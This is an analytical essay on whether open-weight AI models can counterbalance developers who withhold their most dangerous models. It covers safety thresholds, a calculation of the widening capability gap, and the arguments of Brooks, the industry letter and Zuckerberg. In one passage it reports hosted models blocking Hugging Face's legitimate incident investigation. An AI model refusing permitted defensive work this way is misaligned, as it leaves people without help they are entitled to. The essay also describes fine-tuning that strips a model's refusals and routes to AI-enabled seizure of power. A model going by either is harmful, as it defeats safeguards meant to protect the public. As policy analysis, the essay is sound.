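# Whether open-weight AI models can still check concentrated power once the most dangerous models are withheld

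## Open weights, capability thresholds and the idea of a counterweight

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone may download and run on their own computers. A handful of companies keep most of the strongest models on their own servers, and either sell access or reserve them for their own use. Many people therefore see open-weight models as a safeguard against concentrated power, because a company or state has less hold over people who have a model nearly as good as its own. But the leading developers have published safety policies under which a model that proves dangerous enough may have to stay on the developer's servers. If the models withheld for this reason also give their owners the most power, open-weight models may fail as a safeguard when one is most needed.

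### What a person gets with the weights

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it answers questions. Finding the right numbers is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file, and with it the whole model, costs almost nothing.

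A model counts as open-weight if anyone may download its weights, even when the developer keeps the training data and code private. Because most developers do keep them private, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the more familiar term "open-source AI". A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service, or not at all. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the word the same way, to cover both the models behind popular chatbots and those that nobody outside the company has used. A withheld model is one whose weights the developer has decided to keep, whether or not it sells access.

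A customer of a closed model sends each request to the developer's computers, where the developer can read it, refuse it or end the service. Someone who has a model's weights can run it privately, even offline, so a hospital can use it on patient records without sending them to anyone else. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose, such as text in a minority language or legal documents. Some developers sell fine-tuning of closed models too, but on their own servers and terms.

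Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A small number of harmful examples can be enough, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Most users don't need the skill to do this themselves, because one capable team can remove the refusals and post the altered model for everyone else. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues' *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the number of text models altered this way in the thousands.

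Downloaded weights also keep working after the supplier stops providing the model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on July 1 that Fable 5 was again available worldwide. If customers had held the weights on their own disks, no government could have cut off their access this way. It could have banned them from using the model, but a ban would have been much harder to enforce.

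Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) pointed out that ordinary computers are unlikely to be able to run large and powerful models, so being allowed to download a model does not mean being able to use it. People who want to run the largest open-weight models mostly have to buy or rent specialised machines, and whoever rents the machines out gains some of the control that the developer gave up.

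A developer cannot take back model weights once it has published them. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated its GPT-4o model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. Later that year it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which users came to download more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and hoped that people adopted it. Hosting sites can remove a file, which deters casual users, but existing copies remain. Licences do not help much either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it. All this gives a cautious developer a reason to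 wait, since it can still release the weights later.

### From no access to a free download

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and giving it away. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises Solaiman's scheme, which has six levels: fully closed, staged release, use through a hosted website, use through a programming interface (which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open with data and code included.

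A coarser division into four levels of access, from most to least restricted, is enough for considering who has power over whom: use by the developer's own staff only, vetted access for outsiders the developer has approved, a service open to any paying customer, and open weights. One model can be offered at two levels at once. In June 2026 Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. By October, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security professionals could apply for three tiers of access, while the models on general sale blocked most cybersecurity work.

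A developer can also change the level of access to a model over time. Tse and colleagues recount that Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and finally published the weights. Until a developer publishes the weights, it decides who gets access and can change its mind.

### How a capability threshold works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these voluntarily in 2023. Most frameworks cover the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks, and from AI that acts autonomously. They rely largely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as if-then commitments, in which the developer commits to certain steps if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. The level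 of ability that triggers those steps is the capability threshold.

For biological weapons, the developer starts with a threat scenario, perhaps a person with no laboratory training who wants to make and spread a pathogen. It identifies the stages at which such people currently fail and tests whether the model gets them past those stages. Testers might compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift, or the model's improvement over existing tools. The developer sets the threshold in advance, for instance that the model can meaningfully help novices create and use such a weapon. A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards, such as tighter security, limits on what users can get from it and real-time monitoring. The developer then assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model,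 restrict it, withhold it or, under some frameworks, stop developing it.

Capability thresholds are imprecise. Unlike safety standards in aviation and nuclear power, developers' frameworks seldom put a number on acceptable risk, and test results often leave doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025 several developers said they could not rule out that a new model had crossed one, and applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution. Outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies follow their own frameworks.

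The required safeguards are of two kinds. Deployment safeguards limit what users can do with the model, and security safeguards keep thieves from copying the weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes passages in which G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, pairs each of its thresholds with a level of each kind. A developer that has promised to protect the weights from theft can hardly post them for download, so a strict security requirement can rule out open release even where the framework never mentions it.

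### Why a service can pass where the same weights would fail

Many deployment safeguards sit outside the model, which creates another difficulty for open weights. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos-class models had reached a threshold of significant risk, and it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. Anthropic's system sends certain requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The company also keeps customer data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards.

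If Anthropic published the weights, the rerouting and the records would stay on its servers. A developer can ship filters with a model, but Casper and colleagues observe that anyone who has the weights can trivially switch them off. Safeguards added through training, chiefly refusals, remain in the published weights, but they are easy to remove. Removing dangerous material from the training data is a more durable safeguard, since fine-tuning cannot reactivate an ability that the model never learned. Even then, a user can give the model the missing document and ask for help with it.

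Tse and colleagues therefore let evaluators judge a hosted model as the provider runs it, with protections in place, but require them to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced team could get from it after modification. This means an open-weight model reaches an unacceptable level of risk at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. They sort models into three zones. In the green zone, even a maliciously altered version would pose an acceptable risk, and the developer may publish the weights. The yellow zone calls for staged or restricted access, and in the red zone the developer suspends release.

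Hosted and open-weight releases differ in degree. Safeguards on hosted models can fail, and Anthropic itself suspects that no provider can yet block every jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets a model past its protections, but a provider can at least notice the trick and respond to it. It also matters how much risk a release adds beyond existing models and tools, which is called its marginal risk. If an equally able model is already free to download, another may add very little, though many small additions can add up to a large risk.

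### The counterweight claim

The counterweight claim is that when many people hold capable models, those who hold the strongest ones can do less to everybody else. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, makes a commercial version of this claim, arguing that open weights create competition, which keeps the gains of AI from concentrating in a few hands. Several signatories have a financial interest in open models because they sell the chips and cloud computing used to run them. The letter is also mostly about markets, and offers little support for the further claim that open weights limit what a government can do to its citizens or what a company can do to a government.

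The claim combines three things that a widely held model might provide: an alternative supplier, a means of defence, and outside knowledge of what AI can do. A model can provide one without the others.

The most familiar argument for open weights is that they give customers an alternative supplier. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report from the US Commerce Department, noted that established firms may cut off start-ups that threaten them, and that those start-ups could turn to open models instead. A second closed supplier would be a weaker guarantee. During the June 2026 suspension, OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Customers who had lost Fable 5 therefore could not count on OpenAI to replace it. A substitute only needs to be good enough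 for the job. However, NTIA expected open weights to change little among developers of the most advanced models, where computing power is the constraint, and warned that they might make the market look more competitive than it was.

Defence requires more of a model. In July 2026 autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share open models. Its staff wanted AI help with a log of more than 17,000 events, and first tried hosted models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team then did in hours what would usually take days. The attacking agents ran on OpenAI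 models, including one that OpenAI had not yet released.

So an open model was useful for reading the traces of an attack by someone with access to a stronger model. But stopping such an attacker in the act may take a model much closer to the attacker's own, and the signatories of the Microsoft letter themselves say that defenders need comparable capabilities. Vetted access could also have solved Hugging Face's problem, provided that the supplier approved the investigators in time.

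Open weights let outsiders examine for themselves what a model can do, a benefit that gets less attention than it deserves. People who have only a developer's word for what its models can do are badly placed to object to how it uses them. Some research into a model's inner workings is also impossible without the weights. Casper and colleagues credit the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier, the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given time. Researchers learn about the open model this way, but all they learn about a withheld model is that its developer can presumably do at least as much.

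A counterweight can be weaker than the strongest model as long as it keeps the lead from becoming a decisive advantage, one large enough for its holder to override rivals, institutions or the public. If one of a country's ten regiments has newer rifles than the rest, its colonel has an advantage, but he still obeys parliament because the other nine regiments can make him. If his regiment has all the ammunition, he can ignore parliament and the courts. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and much of the disagreement is over whether they can still act as a check, as the older rifles do, or are too far behind to be one, like rifles without ammunition.

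## The argument that open weights stop checking power at the top

The case against relying on open weights as a counterweight does not assume that developers act in bad faith. A company could follow its safety framework to the letter, withhold a dangerous model for good reasons, and still end up with abilities that nobody else can match. The argument has five premises:

1. Open-weight models check the leader (the company or state with the strongest model) only if they come close to the leader's model in the abilities that matter for power.
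2. Developers withhold the weights of models above some capability threshold, T.
3. The abilities that give a decisive advantage lie above T.
4. Developers may use the models they withhold.
5. Nobody else publishes weights above T.

The conclusion is that open-weight models cannot check a leader whose own model has the abilities that give a decisive advantage.

Suppose a company trains a model with those abilities and withholds the weights because the model is above the threshold. Nobody else publishes a model above the threshold either, so people can download only models at or below it. The company can still use its own model, while anyone who wants to resist has to use models that lack the abilities behind the company's advantage.

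An open model can check a company's power without matching the company's best model, as long as it comes close. A model just below the threshold may be nearly as good as one just above it, so the check can continue after the company crosses the threshold. It ends when the company is so far ahead that the best open model is no longer close, and how long that takes depends on how fast AI improves.

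Even if the argument is sound, open weights remain useful for private work such as handling patient records, whatever models the leading developer has. But the argument implies a tradeoff for safety policy, because a developer that sets a lower threshold for withholding models protects the public better from misuse but sooner stops giving it better models.

### How critics can reject each premise

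Some defenders of open weights argue that open models don't need to be nearly as capable as the leading developer's. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a December 2026 essay in *Journal of Democracy*, presents open weights as the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. An activist who wants to translate banned documents needs a private and competent model. It hardly matters whether the government has a better one, though it matters more if the government uses that model to find the activist.

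Others object to the withholding itself. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, wants governments to permit powerful open models by default. Someone can share this criticism of what developers do and still accept that withholding has the consequences the argument describes.

The third premise, that decisive abilities lie above the threshold, is also open to doubt. Most frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI. If a group could take power through persuasion or political strategy instead, a developer might publish a model with those abilities without crossing any threshold, and the group's opponents would have them too. The advantage might also come from computing power. If two groups have equally able models but only one can run a million copies, publishing the weights will not make them equals. In that case the third premise would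 be false, but open weights would still fail as a check.

A government could restrict what developers do with the models they withhold, or require them to share access. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, recommends that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has exclusive access. People who favour this remedy can accept that open weights no longer check power, because they are proposing a different check.

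The premise that nobody else publishes above the threshold is the easiest to refute, since one release anywhere gives everyone the model. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper describes a powerful new open-weight release every few weeks as "the new normal" since DeepSeek's R1. But a single release would restore the check on power only for a while, because the leader would keep improving. Somebody would have to keep publishing at each new level.

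### How fast the gap would widen

A simple calculation shows what a fixed threshold does to the distance between the leader and everyone else. Let t be the number of months since the leader's model crossed the threshold T, and let its ability double every d months:

F(t) = T · 2^(t/d)

Open-weight models follow the same path L months later, until they reach the threshold and stop:

O(t) = min(F(t − L), T)

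The doubling time comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures ability by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, then finding the task length at which an AI model succeeds 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months. For the lag, this section uses 3 months, which is at the short end of current estimates.

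For the first 3 months after the leader crosses the threshold, open models are still below it and keep following, so the leader's model is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d), or 2^(3/3.6), about 1.8. Then the open models reach the threshold and stop, while the leader's model continues to improve. From that point the ratio between them is 2^(t/d), where t is the number of months since the leader crossed the threshold.

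| Months since the leader crossed T | Leader's advantage if open models keep following | Leader's advantage if open models stop at T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 18 | 1.8 times | 32 times |

Suppose the leader crosses the threshold with a model that can complete tasks of 24 hours, or three working days. A year later, its model can complete tasks of about 240 hours, or six working weeks, while the best open model is still at three days. If open models had kept following the leader, the best one would have reached more than three working weeks.

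Once open models stop at the threshold, the formula no longer includes the lag. After 12 months the leader is 10 times ahead, whether open models used to trail by one month or six. We can therefore infer little about what happens after they stop from evidence that open developers catch up quickly, which their supporters often cite.

The leader's advantage depends heavily on how fast models improve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using METR's data, puts the current advantage at 1.74 times, almost the same as the 1.8 above. But it bases this on a longer lag of about 4.4 months and a slower doubling time for closed models of 5.5 months. At that rate, a leader that had crossed the threshold a year earlier would be about 4.5 times ahead instead of 10. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's figures, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling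 time of 3.6 months, but projected that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027.

Progress could also speed up, particularly for a leader that uses its withheld models for research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research. If such help later cut the doubling time to 1.8 months, the leader would be about 100 times ahead after a year. Even if open models stayed 3 months behind, the leader's advantage would grow from 1.8 to 3.2 times.

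Other developers could use open models to speed up their own research, but in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) doubts they would keep pace, because they lack the computing power for training and experiments. The gap is probably already widening, according to danielms, who works for a company that serves open-weight models.

The calculation may overstate the gap because it assumes that the threshold never moves. Developers might raise it as defences improve, for instance if companies that make DNA to order became much better at spotting dangerous requests. If the threshold doubled every 7.2 months, half as fast as the leader's model improves, the leader would be about 3.2 times ahead after a year. To stop the gap from widening, developers would have to raise the threshold as fast as the leader improved, and then it would hardly limit anything.

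Real thresholds apply to specific dangerous abilities rather than to ability in general. A developer might remove virology from the training data and publish a model that is otherwise as good as the one it keeps private. Open models would then stop improving only in the dangerous abilities, and they could still check the leader's power unless it came from those abilities.

### What a tenfold lead in task length means

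A model that can complete tasks ten times as long does not make its owner ten times as powerful. Task length is only a measure of ability, and an imperfect one. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most work in an office or a ministry. Performance varies so much between fields that METR expects the length of task a model can complete to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

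Equal ratios do not represent equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no existing measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as a thermometer does. The table therefore shows that the gap keeps growing if open models stop, but not at what point the leader's advantage becomes decisive.

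The doubling time is more certain than the task lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. One plausible kind of error could make every task length 2.3 times too long or too short, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of that kind would also leave the ratio between two models' task lengths unchanged, because it scales both equally.

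A more serious doubt is whether progress on METR's tasks carries over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what AI managed in practice at OpenAI and 41 times what it managed at Google. The real task length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If ability at real work doubles more slowly, the gap in that ability will also widen more slowly. With a doubling time of 7 months, METR's earlier estimate, the leader would be 3.3 times ahead after a year.

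But some routes to power resemble METR's tasks. An attacker looking for a flaw in a computer system can see at once whether each attempt worked. Winning over a legislature is much messier. The calculation is therefore a better guide to a lead in hacking than to a lead in political strategy.

### Who has made parts of the argument

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Several writers have supplied parts of it, some while arguing for something else, but no single work appears to combine all five premises.

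Forethought comes closest to making this argument in its report on how a few people might get AI abilities that would help them stage a coup. If everyone had those abilities, Forethought argues, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country because others could keep it in check. But it expects developers to withhold the most powerful ones, such as military research and advanced hacking, from the public for safety reasons, and to share less dangerous ones late. Once AI progress accelerates, a delay of a few months could create an enormous gap in abilities. Executives and heads of state might also demand unrestricted access for themselves, and might be able to hide how good their models were.

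This contains most of the argument, including an explicit fear that safety restrictions will concentrate power. But it discusses public access in general and does not consider the case where an outside developer publishes a comparable model. Forethought does expect fewer projects to remain at the frontier, because costs are rising, the first project to automate its research may leave the others behind, and governments may merge projects. That would leave fewer developers able to publish such a model.

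Brooks observed that developers were already holding their best models back. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, having approved the release partly because the model was weaker than its closed ones, including GPT-5, which it launched two days later. Meta, long a champion of open models, had delayed its largest one and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models to itself, citing new safety concerns. Brooks concluded that firms were converging on releasing weaker models openly and keeping frontier models closed, which would leave everyone else dependent on a handful of suppliers.

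But the releases that Brooks described in 2025 fit two different policies. A company might publish whatever is a few months behind its best model, which lets open models keep following and holds the gap at about 1.8 times in the calculation above. Or it might refuse to publish anything above a fixed level of danger, which lets the gap grow without limit. The two policies produce the same releases until the older models also exceed that level.

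Open models might also fall behind even if no safety threshold blocked their release. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that open models would fall behind the frontier because the leading companies had stopped publishing their technical advances. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models …*, a 2025 online essay that faults such scenarios for leaving out open models, quotes that prediction and replies that the gap was, if anything, closing.

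The essay's main target was *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years and open models play almost no part. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in the comments that when progress is that rapid, a lag of one year "means irrelevance". When the essay's author asked for evidence, Kokotajlo pointed to the speed of progress that the scenario assumes, so his claim depends on that assumption. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 12-month lag produces a tenfold gap, whether the cause is a safety policy or slow copying.

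Kokotajlo also thought that terrorists with an open model would probably fail, because the leader's far stronger AI systems would find and stop them. The same systems could also find dissidents or a rival political party. Confidence that the leader can defeat criminals who use open models is therefore a reason to doubt that open models would protect anybody from the leader.

### Predictions that open release will end

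The fifth premise is partly a forecast about what developers and governments will do as models become more dangerous. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, guessed that large AI companies and governments would be somewhat unlikely to keep publishing weights at the highest levels of ability, where models could significantly speed up AI research (perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast) and survive and spread without human help. Greenblatt expects open models to cause many deaths even at lower levels of ability.

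Greenblatt allowed for two exceptions. A developer might underestimate its model, or it might profit from giving the model away, as a chip seller could.

This forecast may soon be tested. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that closed models may already speed up research by about as much as Greenblatt had in mind, although the two measures of progress differ. If open developers stay only a few months behind, they will soon have to decide whether to publish such models.

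In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander (2026) expects governments to stop developers from releasing open weights, whereas Greenblatt expected developers to stop by choice. Alexander argues that the public resists paying to prevent a disaster, then overreacts after a small one. He predicts that criminals will use an open model to do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, or someone will use one in an anthrax attack that kills two people, and the government will panic and ban open weights. He reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Alexander does not campaign for a ban, and says that defenders of open weights deserve the chance to prove him wrong, though he would be shocked if they did.

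Governments could also act without waiting for a disaster. Özcan and colleagues propose that how openly a model is released should depend on its assessed risk, and a government that adopted this would turn a voluntary practice into a rule. In the calculation, either that rule or a ban would keep open models at the level they had reached when the law took effect, and the leader would pull further ahead unless the law also restricted the leader's use of stronger models.

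Some people expect open release to continue. State of AI, which publishes a yearly review of the industry, predicted that a major developer would release, or promise to release, an open-weight model at or near the frontier. It argued that a company that keeps its best weights closed may protect its technical lead but lose software developers and foreign customers to models built elsewhere. As evidence it cited gpt-oss and Reflection AI, an American start-up that raised $2 billion to build open models. Neither example is conclusive, because gpt-oss was deliberately behind the frontier and raising money doesn't guarantee that Reflection AI will publish a model.

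The fifth premise requires every capable developer in every country to stop. Alexander himself notes that the best open-weight models come from China, where an American ban would not apply. Even there, support for open release may be weakening. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI technology. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, interprets the proposal as a possible turn away from openness.

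## The case for keeping frontier weights open

Some people accept that withholding models concentrates power, and conclude that developers should publish even their best models unless someone can show good reason to stop them. Brooks made the fullest case for this in AI Frontiers in August 2025. A year later, much of the technology industry adopted parts of the argument in an open letter, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made it in political terms in an essay.

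### Brooks's argument for openness by default

Brooks argues that governments should permit powerful open models unless solid evidence shows an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. People usually judge a risk by the likelihood and severity of the harm, but Brooks also asks how much confidence those estimates deserve. In August 2025, Brooks saw no such evidence. The 2025 International AI Safety Report had found it unclear whether AI helped cyber attackers more than defenders, and how much it helped anyone make a pandemic pathogen.

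Brooks grants that an open model is easier to misuse than an equally able closed one, and that OpenAI and Anthropic measurably lower some risks by controlling access. But many parties besides the developer can stop an attack. A bank can block a payment, a security firm can fix the flaw a hacker needs, and a company that sells fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control who gets it. These defences work whichever model the attacker used.

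Brooks argues that if open models stay permanently behind, businesses and public agencies will have to rent their most important tools from a few firms, without being able to inspect or adapt them. Brooks calls this "digital feudalism". By Brooks's count, developers had shared more than 38,000 adapted versions of models from the French company Mistral, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Laws that look neutral can also widen the gap between open and closed models. Making developers liable for what others do with a model burdens those who publish weights more, because they cannot monitor its use. Exempting small models does not help, because the exemption does not cover models near the frontier.

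The claim about evidence has held up least well. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the model solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. Success in exercises does not prove that publishing such a model would cause great harm, but it is much stronger evidence than Brooks had.

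Brooks's rule allows restrictions once the evidence is good enough. Applied consistently, it would raise the threshold for withholding a model and make those who want to restrict it prove their case. Open models could become more capable before reaching that threshold, but developers would still withhold those that crossed it. The clearest evidence of harm may also come after release, when nobody can recall the weights. Brooks would accept requiring frontier developers to have outsiders test their models before release and to document the reasons for their decision, but this solves the timing problem only if the tests can detect the danger.

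A legal default also cannot make anyone publish model weights. Brooks acknowledges that if progress keeps requiring enormous spending, perhaps only firms with other large sources of profit will give frontier models away, and possibly only for a time.

### What the open letter defends

The industry's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, responded to a more immediate threat. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked among the most capable anywhere, and officials in Washington debated whether to restrict Chinese models of this kind (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). Twenty-five organisations signed the original letter of July 24, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mistral. The number of signatories doubled within a day, according to Fast Company Middle East's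 *The AI industry is rallying around open models*, and the new ones included OpenAI and Google. Microsoft counted more than 270 by August 3, though Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories argue that open weights spread the gains of AI through competition. They also argue that a few closed models create single points of failure. Such models can be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and the damage is greater when everyone depends on the same ones. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June had just experienced something similar, although the cause was a government order.

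The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argue that this does not justify a ban and that protections should address "real and demonstrated harms". Like Brooks's standard of proof, this approach could mean waiting to act until a published model has done damage.

The letter does not defend publishing the most dangerous models. It asks no company to release anything, sets no capability level below which weights should stay open, and never mentions biological weapons, so a company could sign it in good conscience and still withhold every model above its own threshold. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", which leaves room for later ones. On economic grounds, it recommends saving frontier models for the hardest problems and using cheaper, specialised models for the rest. Only its argument that defenders need models comparable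 to their attackers' implies that open models must keep up with the frontier. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interpreted the letter as an attempt to prevent a US ban or limit on open weights.

Three days after the letter, Nvidia and its partners went further in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, calling for open tools at the frontier that any defender could run and opposing "blanket restrictions" on open frontier systems. They also wanted developers to combine openness with strong safeguards and rigorous evaluation, but did not discuss what should happen when a model fails the evaluation.

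Reflection AI, one of the first signatories, favours openness but still limits what it publishes. It removed material such as malware and working exploits from the training data for its Beam model, then tested whether the model could find software flaws on its own. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines "Limited" cyber risk partly as not materially expanding the threat compared with similar open-weight models, and places Beam in line with those models. A company that publishes only on this condition will not be the first to release a much more dangerous model, but it can follow a less cautious competitor that does.

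Several signatories keep their own best models closed. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI signed even though they offer mostly closed models. Fast Company Middle East was sceptical of the campaign, arguing that investors in frontier developers will not get the returns they want from free models.

But a company can sell closed models and still want open ones to remain legal. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted the letter by saying that the world needs both open and closed frontier models. Forlini (2026) suggests in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI may also have feared a government that decides which models companies can offer. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in late June. Forlini thinks some of the signatories' concern is probably genuine,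 and a commercial interest does not make an argument wrong. Still, the companies best able to release open frontier models did not promise to do so by signing the letter.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg goes further than the letter. He expects superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability) within a few years, and argues that no single system could be benevolent to everyone because people's values conflict. He concludes that safety has to come from a balance of power, as it does in a democracy.

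Zuckerberg illustrates this with a lawsuit. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, one person with a superhuman hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to strengthen their own systems. Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous scenario is that leading developers train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound, because no other system could then check theirs. This is close to the argument against relying on open weights, except that he treats it as a reason to distribute the strongest models.

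The lawsuit is a favourable example because both sides appear before a judge under the same rules, and a good defence can cancel out a good attack. Equal tools would not produce a balance where attacking is much easier than defending.

Most of the distribution Zuckerberg describes would happen without open weights. Meta plans to offer personal AI agents to billions of people, with a free version, an auction for extra computing power and a private mode that Meta cannot see into. For open models he promises only to "resume releasing some". Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would soon do the same for a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2. People who use Meta's agents could not count on them in a dispute with Meta or with a government that can give Meta orders.

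Zuckerberg would also give the government an advantage. He proposes that developers share unfinished models with it so that its engineers can repair critical systems before the public release. He expects the police and the military to have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. That makes it more plausible that they could contain misuse, but it would also help a government that turned on its citizens, which Zuckerberg lists among the main dangers.

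Equal access to models would also not be enough if AI began to improve itself. Zuckerberg accepts that a self-improving system might learn to use computing power so efficiently that it outweighed everyone else combined. He proposes that several developers reach that stage at about the same time, and that they and the cloud companies devote most of their computing power to people's own goals. Other large companies would then check the leader, which could work without published weights.

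In the essay, Zuckerberg also commits Meta to having its independent board of directors approve the safety criteria for model releases and review whether each release meets them, because he thinks no one, including him, should decide alone. He encourages other developers to do the same. But he does not state the criteria or say whether publishing weights would have to meet a stricter standard than offering a service. The board could approve a capability threshold much like those of other developers, and Meta would then withhold weights for the reasons he warns about.

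### Whether broad access favours defenders in cybersecurity

The letter and the essay both rely on the claim that defenders gain more than attackers when everyone has the same model. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) gives several reasons to expect attackers to benefit more. Attackers need only one success while defenders have to stop every attack, repairs take time to reach all affected machines, and an unreliable AI tool is more acceptable to an attacker who can try again than to someone who runs a power station. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling that suggests experts increasingly expect attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term.

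*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found less of an imbalance in contests where AI agents attacked and defended computer systems at the same time. When a defence counted only if the system also stayed in service, there was no statistically significant difference between the success of attackers and defenders. However, these contests leave out some of the defenders' worst problems, such as a hospital that takes months to install a software fix.

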